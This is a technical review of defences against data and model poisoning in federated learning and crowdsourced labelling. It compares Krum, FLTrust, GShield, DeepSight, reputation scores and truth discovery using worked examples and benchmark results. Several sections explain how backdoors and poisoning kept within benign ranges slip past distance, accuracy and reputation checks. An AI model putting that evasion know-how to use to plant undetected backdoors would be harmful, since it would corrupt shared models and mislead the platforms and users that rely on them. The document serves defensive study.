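The theorems describe the worst case a server could face, while experiments test particular checks against particular attacks. *FLTrust* (2020), which proposes a check based on trusted data, also shows that a backdoor can succeed with little or no increase in test error, so a platform has to measure something else to catch it. In one experiment, 100 workers with uneven data trained a digit recogniser by plain averaging. The test error was 4% without an attack and 2% when 20 of the workers planted a backdoor, which succeeded 100% of the time. The attacked model may have been more accurate because the attackers' extra examples made the training data more varied. On sensor data from the phones of 30 real people, the same kind of attack raised the error from 3% to 4% and succeeded 81% of the time.

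### Size and distance

In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length for updates and shrinks any longer update to that maximum without changing its direction. If the maximum is 2, an update of length 10 is shortened to 2, while an update of length 1.9 passes unchanged. Clipping does not identify attackers, and it restrains only those who send unusually large updates.

Krum compares updates with one another. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious worker can force any result it likes on a server that uses plain averaging, and they proposed Krum as a replacement. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ workers are malicious, and then:

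1. It measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

Only the nearest updates count because a few extreme ones could otherwise distort every score. The proof requires that $2f+2<n$ and that all honest updates come from the same distribution.

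Suppose seven workers send updates to a model with one parameter, and the server allows for two malicious workers. Each score then uses the three nearest updates.

| Worker | Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B, honest | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| C, honest | 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| D, honest | 1.4 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 0.22 |
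| E, honest with rare data | 2.0 | 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.64 | 1.09 |
| F, malicious | 1.7 | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.43 |
| G, malicious | 3.0 | 1.00 + 1.69 + 2.56 | 5.25 |

Krum adopts C's update, 1.2. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, would take the best five and get 1.28. Multi-Krum rejects the extreme attacker G, but it accepts the malicious worker F and rejects the honest worker E. In a real model with millions of parameters, an update can be close to the others in total distance and still contain a change that matters for a few inputs.

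Practitioners have preferred Multi-Krum for years, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper bounds $\kappa$, which measures how far a rule's output can be from the honest average, for Krum and Multi-Krum. With 20 workers, two of them malicious, the formulas put $\kappa$ between 1 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages 18 updates. The minimum for any rule is 0.125.

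Krum reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks, because it discards all but one worker's update. In the *FLTrust* experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Krum had a test error of 54% without an attack, compared with 16% for plain averaging. An untargeted attack designed for Krum raised its error to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Krum did stop a backdoor attack in which malicious workers enlarged their updates; the attack's success rate was 7%, compared with 100% under plain averaging.

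### Direction and clustering

Other checks compare the directions of updates, usually by cosine similarity. This is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Unlike distance, it does not depend on the updates' size.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns what honest workers' updates look like. The server compares the last-layer part of each worker's update with the others, divides the workers into two clusters, and treats the larger, denser cluster as honest. During an initial period of 5, 10 or 15 rounds, assumed to be free of attackers, it records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in that cluster. Afterwards it accepts only workers whose scores are close enough to the mean. If the mean were 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.05, a worker with a score of 0.68 would be 2.4 standard deviations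 away, and a threshold of 2 would exclude it.

The tests used 50 workers with uneven data, of whom between 5% and 25% gave one class false labels. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of network attacks, overall F1 barely registered the damage. After five clean rounds, the results were:

| Rule | Malicious share | Overall F1 | Recall on the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5% | 0.974 | 86.3% |
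| Krum | 25% | 0.975 | 54.0% |
| GShield | 5% | 0.982 | 91.1% |
| GShield | 25% | 0.981 | 83.7% |

Under Krum, recall on the attacked class fell by 32 points while F1 rose slightly. On a second network dataset, CIC-Darknet2020, with 25% malicious workers, recall was 76.8% under GShield and below 0.3% under all four other methods. The other methods' overall F1 also fell on this dataset, to between 0.70 and 0.72.

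These experiments favour GShield in that the attackers always waited until the clean rounds were over. An attacker present from the start could become part of the baseline. Sameera and colleagues also don't report how many honest workers GShield excluded. Even in the clean rounds, GShield discards everyone outside the dominant cluster as low-quality, which could easily include an honest worker with rare data.

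DeepSight tries to avoid this mistake by inferring what kind of data each worker trained on. According to *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it compares the scores that the workers' models predict, the size of the changes to each model, and the direction of the changes to one set of parameters. DeepSight clusters workers with similar results and labels a model suspicious if few of its measurements exceed a threshold, because honest models typically exceed it more often. The server removes a whole cluster if it contains too many suspicious models, so it can keep an unusual honest worker if the others in its cluster look honest. The method works only if poisoned training data leaves a recognisable pattern in the update.

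### Comparison with data the server trusts

*FLTrust* gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, 100 examples in the main experiments. In each round, the server trains the shared model on this dataset and obtains its own update. It then processes each worker's update in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the worker's update and its own. This is the worker's trust score, and negative values become zero.
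2. It rescales the worker's update to the length of its own.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

If three workers have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, their weights are two thirds, one third and zero. An honest majority is not necessary, because the reference comes from the server and not from the other workers.

The tests covered six datasets with 20% of workers malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any of the attacks, including one its inventors designed to defeat it. Plain averaging had an error of up to 90% under several of the same attacks. The backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust on any dataset, compared with 96% against median aggregation on CIFAR-10.

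However, that backdoor attack relied on enlarged updates, and step 2 removes any advantage from size. When the researchers left out that step in a test on digits, the same attack raised the error from 5% to 94%. The low success rates may therefore be due more to the limit on size than to the trust score recognising a backdoor.

The trusted data also has to resemble the workers' data. A hundred examples are too few to train a good model (a digit classifier the server trained on them had an error of 21%), but they can indicate roughly which direction the model should move in. The server gives little or no weight to an honest worker whose data moves the model in a different direction.

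*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, which is meant to work without real trusted data. The server saves the shared models from the first 25 or 30 rounds and constructs 100 artificial examples, chosen so that training an early saved model on them should produce roughly the model saved 15 rounds later. It then measures the loss of every worker's model on these examples, clusters the losses and accepts the models in the largest cluster. This only works if malicious models have clearly different losses on the artificial examples. The saved models must also be fairly clean. To make this more likely, the server keeps only the largest cluster of workers in each early round, which again assumes that most workers are honest and alike.

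### Consistency over rounds

A worker may behave normally in any single round but oddly over several. FLDetector predicts each worker's next model from earlier ones and flags workers whose models keep diverging from the prediction. This works only if attackers are less predictable than honest workers.

*FLTrust* and GShield report how good the final model was but not how many workers their methods classified correctly. Dou and colleagues measured this for several detectors on five image datasets. In the attack runs, 30% of workers were malicious. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the datasets. The last column combines two backdoor attacks, one that enlarges updates and one that divides the backdoor among several workers.

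| Detector | Honest workers flagged with no attacker present | Workers classified correctly under backdoor attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 32–48% | 79–100% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% | 75–89% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% | 80–94% |
| SafeFL with clustering | 0–2% | 94–100% |

When 30% of workers are malicious, a detector that flags nobody would classify 70% of workers correctly, so 75% is a poor result. When some attackers enlarged their updates and others divided a backdoor among themselves, FLDetector classified 69% correctly on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than flagging nobody. The first column matters most to a platform that is rarely attacked. On most of these datasets, FLDetector would exclude at least a third of the platform's honest workers in a typical round.

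The SafeFL results come from the method's inventors and need independent confirmation, because some of the figures are inconsistent. The paper's false positive and false negative rates match its accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped. A second version of SafeFL flags every worker whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them. With 30% of workers malicious, this rule can't classify more than about 80% correctly, yet the paper reports between 89% and 100%.

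*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reported poor results for FLDetector, which often failed to identify the malicious workers. The paper attributed these failures to uneven data among honest workers.

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, use a simpler signal, the training loss each worker reports. The server calculates the percentage change in this loss since the previous round. A fall from 2.0 to 1.8 is a 10% change, and a jump from 1.8 to 3.6 is a 100% change. The server flags a worker if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high, which may indicate a free-rider. It gives a flagged worker less weight for several rounds, then restores the weight if it doesn't flag the worker again.

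In the only test, five workers, one of them malicious, trained a digit recogniser for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84% with the check and 41% under plain averaging. Bhaskar and colleagues give no detection rates. They describe an attacker who falsifies its reported loss, but plain averaging ignores reported losses, so the attacker must also have done something else to halve the accuracy. They don't explain what. The method's main weakness is that it relies on losses the workers report themselves, so a worker who sends a harmful update and reports a steadily falling loss would pass.

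### Tests by other workers

The server can also have workers test one another's models on their own private data, as the FLShield scheme does. This requires no trusted dataset and draws on a wider range of examples than the server could collect. A malicious tester can lie, so the server has to combine several reports.

These tests can still miss damage to rare classes. If three of 50 workers hold examples of a rare class and the server chooses five testers at random, there is a 72% chance that none of the five holds the class, and the test then cannot measure damage to it. If one tester holds it, that tester's report will disagree with the other four, and a rule that discards outlying reports will remove the only useful one. Adding testers hardly helps detect a backdoor, because the attacker's chosen feature is normally absent from all their data.

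### The defences under one set of conditions

Inventors have tested most defences themselves, on attacks they chose. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against the same 15 attacks, using two image datasets (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10), two training procedures, and data spread either evenly or unevenly among workers, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks manipulated updates and were mainly untargeted. The other seven were designed to cause particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors. The benchmark measures the final model and does not report true or false positive rates.

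Each figure in the table is an average over the attacks, training procedures and data distributions.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Success rate of targeted attacks: MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
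| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% | no result |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Norm clipping helped against untargeted attacks but did almost nothing against targeted ones, although the 2019 work that proposed it had reported that it could suppress backdoors. FLTrust was the best of these defences against untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it 46.3% of the time. This is far above the 3% maximum in its inventors' tests, which included only one backdoor attack. Krum and Multi-Krum protected well against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but under untargeted attacks on MNIST they were less accurate than plain averaging. An operator who had tested only one dataset or one kind of attack could easily have chosen the wrong defence. DeepSight failed to run in some CIFAR-10 settings because its thresholds did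 not suit them.

Krum's protection also lowered the model's accuracy. On MNIST with uneven data, when workers trained for only one step per round, accuracy under targeted attacks was 75.7% with Krum and 94.7% with plain averaging.

The most widely used backdoor attack in the benchmark came closest to leaving performance metrics unchanged. Averaged over the defences, the model's accuracy on MNIST was 94.2% with the attack and 95.1% without it. On CIFAR-10 it was 69.7% with the attack and 71.2% without it. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10.

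Uneven data made most defences much weaker. With one training step per round on MNIST, accuracy under untargeted attacks changed as follows:

| Defence | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| DeepSight | 80.1% | 35.8% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Without an attack, uneven data lowered average accuracy across the defences only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so unevenness alone doesn't explain the losses under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. FLTrust is the main exception for untargeted attacks, but the benchmark gave FLTrust's server trusted data from the same distribution as the workers' data.

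### Poisoning kept within benign ranges

Attackers can try to keep the values they submit within the range that honest workers produce. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single malicious worker could make the model misclassify chosen inputs while accuracy and update statistics stayed close to normal. In the 2025 benchmark, this attack succeeded 43% of the time on MNIST and 5% of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences.

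Later work extended the idea to other measurements. An attack presented at USENIX Security in 2025 kept performance, prediction entropy (a measure of a model's uncertainty) and dissimilarity from other workers within benign ranges. An IJCAI paper from the same year studied attackers who aim for a preset loss of accuracy, and a 2026 AAAI paper studied attacks that change only part of the model. This research shows that poisoning kept within benign ranges can pass checks on size, distance and accuracy.

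Two of the benchmark's attacks stayed within those ranges by keeping malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as honest updates are to one another. With one training step per round on MNIST, average accuracy under these attacks was 87% and 88% when the data was even, and 28% and 26% when it was uneven. Uneven data spreads the honest updates further apart, so a harmful update can differ more from them and still fall within the normal range. A stricter distance limit would exclude honest workers too. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the first attack reduced accuracy by 8 points with even data and by 13 with uneven data. Unlike a backdoor, losses this large show up in the main-task metrics.

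### Whether a better metric would close the gap

In some cases, these attacks succeed only because the checks measure the wrong thing. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on fairness using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Fairness here means that, among people who truly belong to the positive class, the model identifies the same share in each group. Some malicious workers falsified the group recorded for each person, and others disturbed the updates.

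With median aggregation and evenly spread data, the attack lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 65.7% but widened the gap between groups from 12.7 to 21.1 percentage points. FLTrust also missed the change, and its gap rose from 10.3 to 19.7 points while accuracy fell by about one point. GuardFed reduces FLTrust's trust score for any worker whose model treats the groups differently on the server's data. Under the same attack, GuardFed had a gap of 4.8 points and an accuracy of 65.8%.

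Part of that improvement arises because GuardFed also trains its reference model to be fair, and GuardFed's gap was only 4.4 points without an attack. But the attack hardly widened that gap, whereas it nearly doubled FLTrust's. The earlier checks failed because they used a poor statistic, and a server with suitable data could have used a better one. Similarly, an operator who knew which class mattered could have seen the fall in recall in GShield's experiments by checking per-class accuracy.

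Other failures would affect any statistic computed from the updates, most clearly the copying attack that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, which the benchmark also includes. In the benchmark, copying lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points on MNIST and 5.7 on CIFAR-10, while random noise, which is not designed to resemble honest updates, lowered it by 29 and 21 points. Much of the damage in the benchmark therefore came from attacks that a better check could have caught, and FLTrust did catch many of them.

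FLTrust added new information, a set of clean examples, as well as a new formula. Clean examples show roughly where an honest update should point, but they don't contain a backdoor's chosen feature. That information may only become available after the model is in use and someone notices a strange mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes FLForensics, a method that starts from such a misclassified input and searches saved training records for the workers responsible. FLForensics classified all or nearly all workers correctly in every experiment. But a version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest workers on CIFAR-10, because some honest workers had influenced the model's answer to that input in much the same way as the attackers.

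## What experiments on worker selection and reputation found

With a reputation score, the results of a worker's past detection checks affect which tasks they get and how much their updates count. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) proposed such a score in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, when most systems chose workers at random or by their devices' resources.

### From check results to a score

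In this scheme, a task publisher admits only candidates whose reputation exceeds a threshold. During training, the publisher runs detection checks on the updates and records each round as positive or negative for each worker. One check rejects updates that have a negative influence on the model. Another, FoolsGold, adjusts a worker's influence according to how similar its updates are to those of others. The publisher also compares each worker's computing time with the size of its dataset, to find workers who trained on only part of their data. In its simplest form, the score is:

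$$T = (1-u)\,\frac{p}{p+q} + \gamma u$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of positive and negative rounds, $u$ is the probability that a message gets lost on the network, and $\gamma$ sets how much credit a worker receives for that uncertainty. The full version gives recent rounds more weight and adds the opinions of other publishers, which the scheme stores on a blockchain to prevent tampering.

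The table applies the simple formula to four imaginary workers after 20 rounds, with $u = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Both malicious workers attack in every round.

| Worker | Share of rounds the checks flag | Positive | Negative | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Honest, rare data | 25% | 15 | 5 | 0.725 |
| Malicious, conspicuous | 95% | 1 | 19 | 0.095 |
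| Malicious, normal-looking | 5% | 19 | 1 | 0.905 |

A threshold of 0.8 would admit the normal-looking attacker and exclude the honest worker with rare data. Over many rounds, a worker's score settles at a value that depends only on how often the worker passes the checks. Reputation can therefore help if the checks flag an attacker even slightly more often than they flag honest workers, because averaging over rounds removes the effect of chance. If the checks flag the attacker less often than some honest workers, more rounds make it more certain that the attacker will rank above those workers.

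Kang and colleagues simulated a worker who behaved well for six tasks and then misbehaved 80% of the time while working for 30 publishers. The worker's reputation began to fall as soon as the misbehaviour started. In a separate test with ten workers and handwritten digits, a higher reputation threshold led to a more accurate model. But the two attackers in that test had changed the labels of 90% of their training examples, which made them easy to find. These results show how the reputation score responds to misconduct that the checks detect, but not what happens when the checks detect nothing.

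### Earning trust before an attack

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, a 2025 paper on a defence for mobile networks, describes two ways to abuse a reputation score. An attacker might behave well to gain trust and attack later, and colluding workers might raise one another's scores on platforms where workers grade their peers. *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a 2023 survey by Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, lists several more attacks on trust scores, including on-off attacks, in which a worker alternates between good and bad behaviour, and whitewashing, in which a worker with a bad record returns under a new identity.

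How well a platform resists whitewashing depends on the reputation it gives newcomers. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts every worker at the maximum score of 1, so opening a new account erases any penalty. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) starts newcomers at zero. In its simulation, a malicious worker who became honest at round 100 needed until about round 360 to reach the average reputation of good workers. Attackers who open new accounts therefore face a long wait to build reputation, but so do honest newcomers. An honest worker who turned malicious at round 100 lost reputation quickly at first but did not reach the bad workers' average until around round 260.

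*Fast, Private, and Protected* also has an unusual penalty rule, in which the server lowers the reputation of everyone who took part in a round if the model's error then rises by more than a set factor. Successful rounds gradually restore it. The rule is meant to penalize attackers more often, since honest workers should take part in bad rounds only by chance. It works less well as the number of attackers grows. Suppose the server draws five of 50 workers per round and any attacker can spoil a round. With one attacker, an honest worker would share 8% of its rounds with that attacker. With ten, it would share 61% of its rounds with at least one of them, and most honest workers would be penalized repeatedly. Poisoning that leaves the error unchanged would trigger no penalty, so the attacker would keep the maximum score.

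An undetected attacker gains more when a platform bases more decisions on one score. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a single reputation score determines which workers take part, how much each update counts, and how much weight each worker has in the group's vote on a new model. Its developers tested the system on 1,000 machines across three cloud providers. It updates trust partly using a public test benchmark and is limited to tasks with checkable answers. A worker whose backdoor left the benchmark results unchanged could gain influence over all three decisions, including the vote on whether to accept the poisoned model.

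### Combining several kinds of evidence

A score based on several measurements should be harder to earn dishonestly. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three: whether an update points in the same direction as the worker's earlier ones, how far it lies from the round's average, and how regularly the worker participates and responds. A worker whose score is too low has less influence or none. A good round adds 0.05 to the reputation, and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15. The larger penalty is meant to stop workers from making up for attacks with good behaviour. A worker's reputation stays level if the server finds one round in four suspicious, since three gains of 0.05 cancel one loss of 0.15. An honest worker wrongly suspected that often would never build up a good reputation.

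The experiments used 100 workers with uneven data, about 20 of them malicious. The table gives F1 scores after 200 rounds on three image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Honest in 70% of rounds, malicious in 30% | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| ALIE, which imitates the statistics of honest updates | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |

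These scores probably describe the model's own predictions, although Younesi and colleagues present them as scores for detecting malicious workers. The first row can't measure detection, because that test had no malicious workers. The scores also fall sharply in the same two cases in which the model's loss rises sharply, from 0.46 to 2.16 on SVHN and from 1.49 to 3.85 on CIFAR-10. Whichever they measure, *FLARE* coped with attackers who alternated between good and bad rounds but failed on two of three datasets against attackers whose updates looked statistically honest. A platform would have noticed the damage in both failures, since the loss more than doubled.

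### A reputation tied to a geometric filter

Bouchiha and Blanc argue that a worker's reputation is only as trustworthy as the check used to calculate it, and that earlier platforms used the wrong check. One example is *AutoDFL* (Dif, Bouchiha and colleagues, 2025), a blockchain-based platform that scores workers automatically. Its server measures how much each update raises accuracy and lowers loss, then accepts the best-scoring updates. SSMTD, a second system in the comparison, scores workers by how closely their updates agree with a reference model, tracks that agreement over time, and filters out workers below the median.

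Their own framework, R2CFL, uses no test data. It judges updates by how close they are to one another:

1. The server replaces each update with an average of that update and its $k$ nearest neighbours. This is nearest-neighbour mixing. At first all members of the group count equally, and over time those with higher reputations count for more.
2. It applies Multi-Krum to the mixed updates and accepts a fixed number of them, 13 out of 20 in the main setting.
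3. It gives each worker a score for the round, based partly on acceptance and partly on whether the worker's update was closer to the others than the median update was.
4. It adds the round's score to a running average, the worker's reputation within the task.
5. When the task ends, it uses that average to revise the long-term reputation that decides who is admitted to future tasks.

Mixing reduces the random differences between updates, but it can also erase the difference between an unusual honest worker and an attacker. In the earlier example of Krum, seven workers sent updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 1.7 and 3.0. The 2.0 came from an honest worker with rare data and the 1.7 from an attacker. If the server averages each update with its three nearest neighbours, both become 1.575, because both groups consist of 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. Multi-Krum then cannot distinguish them. Reputation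 could separate the two workers only if their updates had already differed in earlier rounds.

The long-term update in step 5 is:

$$R_{\text{new}} = m\,R_{\text{old}} + (1-m)\,L$$

Here $L$ is the reputation the worker earned within the task, and $m$ is the weight given to the worker's previous reputation. The server uses a smaller $m$ if $L$ is below the average reputation of all workers, so a bad task has a larger effect than a good one. Suppose $m$ is 0.8 after a good task and 0.4 after a bad one. A worker with a reputation of 0.50 who earns 0.9 rises to 0.58. If the worker earns only 0.1 on the next task, the reputation drops to 0.29. An attacker who passes the filter and earns 0.9 every time would climb from 0.50 to 0.77 in five tasks, as would an honest worker with the same scores.

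The weight $m$ also grows with the number of tasks a worker has completed. It is close to zero for a newcomer, whose reputation depends almost entirely on the result of the latest task. A new account can therefore earn a good reputation quickly, unlike in the co-utility scheme.

### Accuracy scores compared with distances

Bouchiha and Blanc tested the filters with 20 workers, six of them malicious, on the image datasets FashionMNIST (clothing), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. They split the data among the workers either evenly or with moderate skew. Two of the three attacks, Neurotoxin and A3FL, planted backdoors between rounds 60 and 80 and hardly affected the main task. The third was untargeted and ran throughout training. The table gives the range of results for the two backdoor attacks across the three datasets.

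| Method | What it measures | True positive rate, even data | True positive rate, uneven data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDFL | Accuracy and loss | 0.18–0.98 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.24–0.31 |
| SSMTD | Agreement with a reference | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Multi-Krum | Distance | 0.96–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.25–0.26 |
| Mixing, then Multi-Krum | Distance | 0.96–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.24–0.26 |
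| R2CFL | Distance and reputation | 0.96–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.22–0.26 |

AutoDFL caught between 85% and nearly 100% of the attackers in the untargeted attack, because their updates made the model less accurate. It was unreliable against backdoors. Rejecting seven of the 20 workers at random would catch 35% of the attackers on average. AutoDFL did only moderately better than that with uneven data, and in its worst case, traffic signs with even data, it caught 18% of the attackers while rejecting 31% of honest workers. The malicious workers scored better than the honest ones on accuracy and loss, and the backdoor succeeded almost every time. AutoDFL was also slow because it has to test every update, taking 17 seconds to process 20 updates, compared with 0.3 seconds for R2CFL.

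Distance-based filters caught nearly all the attackers in these tests, and backdoors succeeded in under 10% of cases on the clothing dataset. So the attacks barely changed accuracy, but their updates still had unusual positions relative to the others. DeepSight, which also inspects updates, flagged no attackers in any test, so inspecting updates alone was not enough.

Reputation contributed little to this result. R2CFL's true positive rates were within one percentage point of those for mixing and Multi-Krum without reputation. Bouchiha and Blanc acknowledge that reputation follows the filter's performance without improving it.

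### What the quota does to honest workers

A false positive rate of about 25% would be hard to accept on a paying platform. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, 20 of them malicious, the platform would flag 245 honest workers to catch 19 attackers.

Much of this rate probably comes from the quota. A server that accepts 13 of 20 updates has to reject seven. When six attackers are active, it must reject at least one of the 14 honest workers, or 7%. When nobody attacks, all seven rejected workers are honest, and the false positive rate is 35%. Multi-Krum's results without attackers match this arithmetic exactly, with 35% of workers wrongly rejected at a quota of 13 and 50% at a quota of ten. In the main backdoor tests, the attackers were active for only about 20 rounds, so in every other round the server rejected only honest workers.

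The quota may also explain why R2CFL's false positive rate rose when the A3FL attack began later, from 0% for a start at round 0 to 7% at round 30 and 13% at round 60. A later start means more attack-free rounds, in which a quota can exclude only honest workers. Bouchiha and Blanc instead suggest that a late attacker has had more time to blend in with honest workers. But the true positive rate hardly changed (99% for the earliest start and 98% for the latest), so attackers who behaved well for 60 rounds did not become much harder to catch.

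Some of R2CFL's false positive rates are too low for the stated quota. Under the untargeted attack they were between 0.1% and 0.4%, but with a quota of 13 they should be at least 7%. Without attackers, R2CFL rejected 19% of workers, but the quota requires it to reject 35%. R2CFL must have accepted more workers than Multi-Krum did, so its lower false positive rates aren't evidence that it is better at telling attackers from honest workers.

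A quota also limits how many attackers the server can reject. With nine attackers among 20 workers, at least two would get through every round. A platform would have to know roughly how many attackers to expect, and it would exclude honest workers whenever it guessed too high.

Detection became less reliable in larger groups. As the number of workers rose from 20 to 100, R2CFL's true positive rate fell from 96% to 86%, and the model's accuracy from about 87.5% to 83%. If 30 of the 100 workers were malicious, about four would pass the filter in each round. Bouchiha and Blanc attribute the decline to the greater variety of honest updates. They also kept the number of neighbours at five, so each mixed update drew on a much smaller share of the group.

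### Reputations that nobody earned

Bouchiha and Blanc simulated the reputations they report, using each filter's measured true and false positive rates as probabilities to decide at random whether a simulated worker passed each round. With R2CFL's rates and uneven clothing data, honest workers ended with an average reputation of 0.82 and malicious ones with 0.10. AutoDFL's malicious workers reached 0.42 on the same data. The reputations match the detection rates largely because the simulation used those rates as inputs, though the paper presents the match as a strength of the model.

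Drawing the results at random also assumes that all honest workers are equally likely to fail. A false positive rate of 25% could mean that every honest worker fails in a quarter of the rounds, or that a quarter of the honest workers fail in every round. Everyone keeps a fairly good reputation in the first case, but in the second, three or four of the 14 lose theirs and might never work on the platform again. The second case is more likely if those workers hold unusual data, because their updates will be unusual in every round. The simulation can't show this, so it is only weak evidence that the reputations are fair to honest workers.

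DeepSight flagged nobody, and malicious workers kept a reputation of 0.76, compared with 0.97 for honest workers. Since both groups passed the filter equally often, the simulation must have lowered the malicious workers' scores for another reason, probably through the part of the score that depends on distance. The same penalty may explain some of the gap between honest and malicious workers under the other filters.

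The experiments did not follow workers from one task to the next, so they did not test whether the scheme stops attackers from gaining trust over several tasks. They also did not include an attacker who adapted to R2CFL, as other researchers had published the three attacks between 2021 and 2023, before R2CFL existed. The high detection rates are evidence that distance can reveal backdoors that accuracy misses. However, the filter and the reputation both depend on that distance, so an attacker who kept updates close to those of honest workers would remove the signal they use.

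### Test questions for people who label data

A platform that buys labels can test workers more directly, because it holds the items and can mix in some whose answers it already knows. It then measures each worker's error rate on these test questions. A malicious worker who mislabels 5% of items would make one error on average in 20 test questions, and would have a 36% chance of making none. An honest worker who carelessly mislabels 5% of items would have the same chances, so this error rate can't distinguish the two.

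Most honest workers are less accurate than that. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used two real datasets, one on matching products and one on judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Ordinary workers answered correctly about 80% of the time in both. The table shows what would happen on a 20-question test if errors were independent.

| Platform's rule | Malicious workers flagged (5% errors) | Honest workers flagged (20% errors) |
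|---|---|---|
| Flag anyone with at least one error | 64% | 99% |
| Flag anyone with at least four errors | 1.6% | 59% |

Either rule would exclude far more honest workers than attackers. Adding test questions helps only if honest workers are more accurate than attackers. If honest workers made errors on 2% of items, the platform would need about 500 test questions per person to catch 95% of attackers at a 1% false positive rate. Workers answered an average of only 141 questions in total in one dataset and 235 in the other.

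Which questions a worker gets wrong can be more informative than how many. Suppose an attacker answers everything correctly except items with one chosen feature, which make up 5% of the collection. Twenty randomly chosen test questions would contain one such item on average, and a single mistake would look like carelessness. But if the platform included ten questions with that feature, the attacker would fail all ten, which an honest worker with a 5% error rate would almost never do. The platform can write those questions only if it knows which feature the attacker chose, and with a backdoor it usually doesn't.

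### Agreement between workers

A platform can also give each item to several people and take the majority answer. This works without test questions and protects better with more answers per item. The product dataset had three answers per item and the tweet dataset had 20.

Suppose three people answer each yes-or-no question and honest workers are right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10% of items. If a tenth of the workers are malicious and always answer wrongly, the error rate nearly doubles to 19%. If they instead lie only about a chosen 2% of the items and otherwise answer like honest workers, the error rate on those items still rises to 19%, but the overall rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

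Majority voting treats all workers equally. More advanced methods estimate how reliable each worker is and weight their answers by that estimate. The Dawid–Skene model, one of the best known, estimates how often each worker is right when the true answer is yes and how often when it is no. This can expose a worker who regularly turns one answer into the other. The model isn't designed to expose a worker who lies only about items with a particular feature, because it doesn't use the items' content.

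### Truth discovery and attempts to poison it

Truth discovery is the general name for methods that estimate the right answers and the workers' reliability together. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied two such methods for numerical answers. One of them, CRH, starts with equal weights and alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates each item's value as the weighted average of the workers' answers.
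2. It gives each worker a new weight, the logarithm of all workers' combined distance from the estimates divided by that worker's own distance.

The method stops when the values settle. Workers who usually agree with the estimates get high weights, so their answers count for more when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement reflects expertise, but it also benefits a malicious worker who is accurate on most items.

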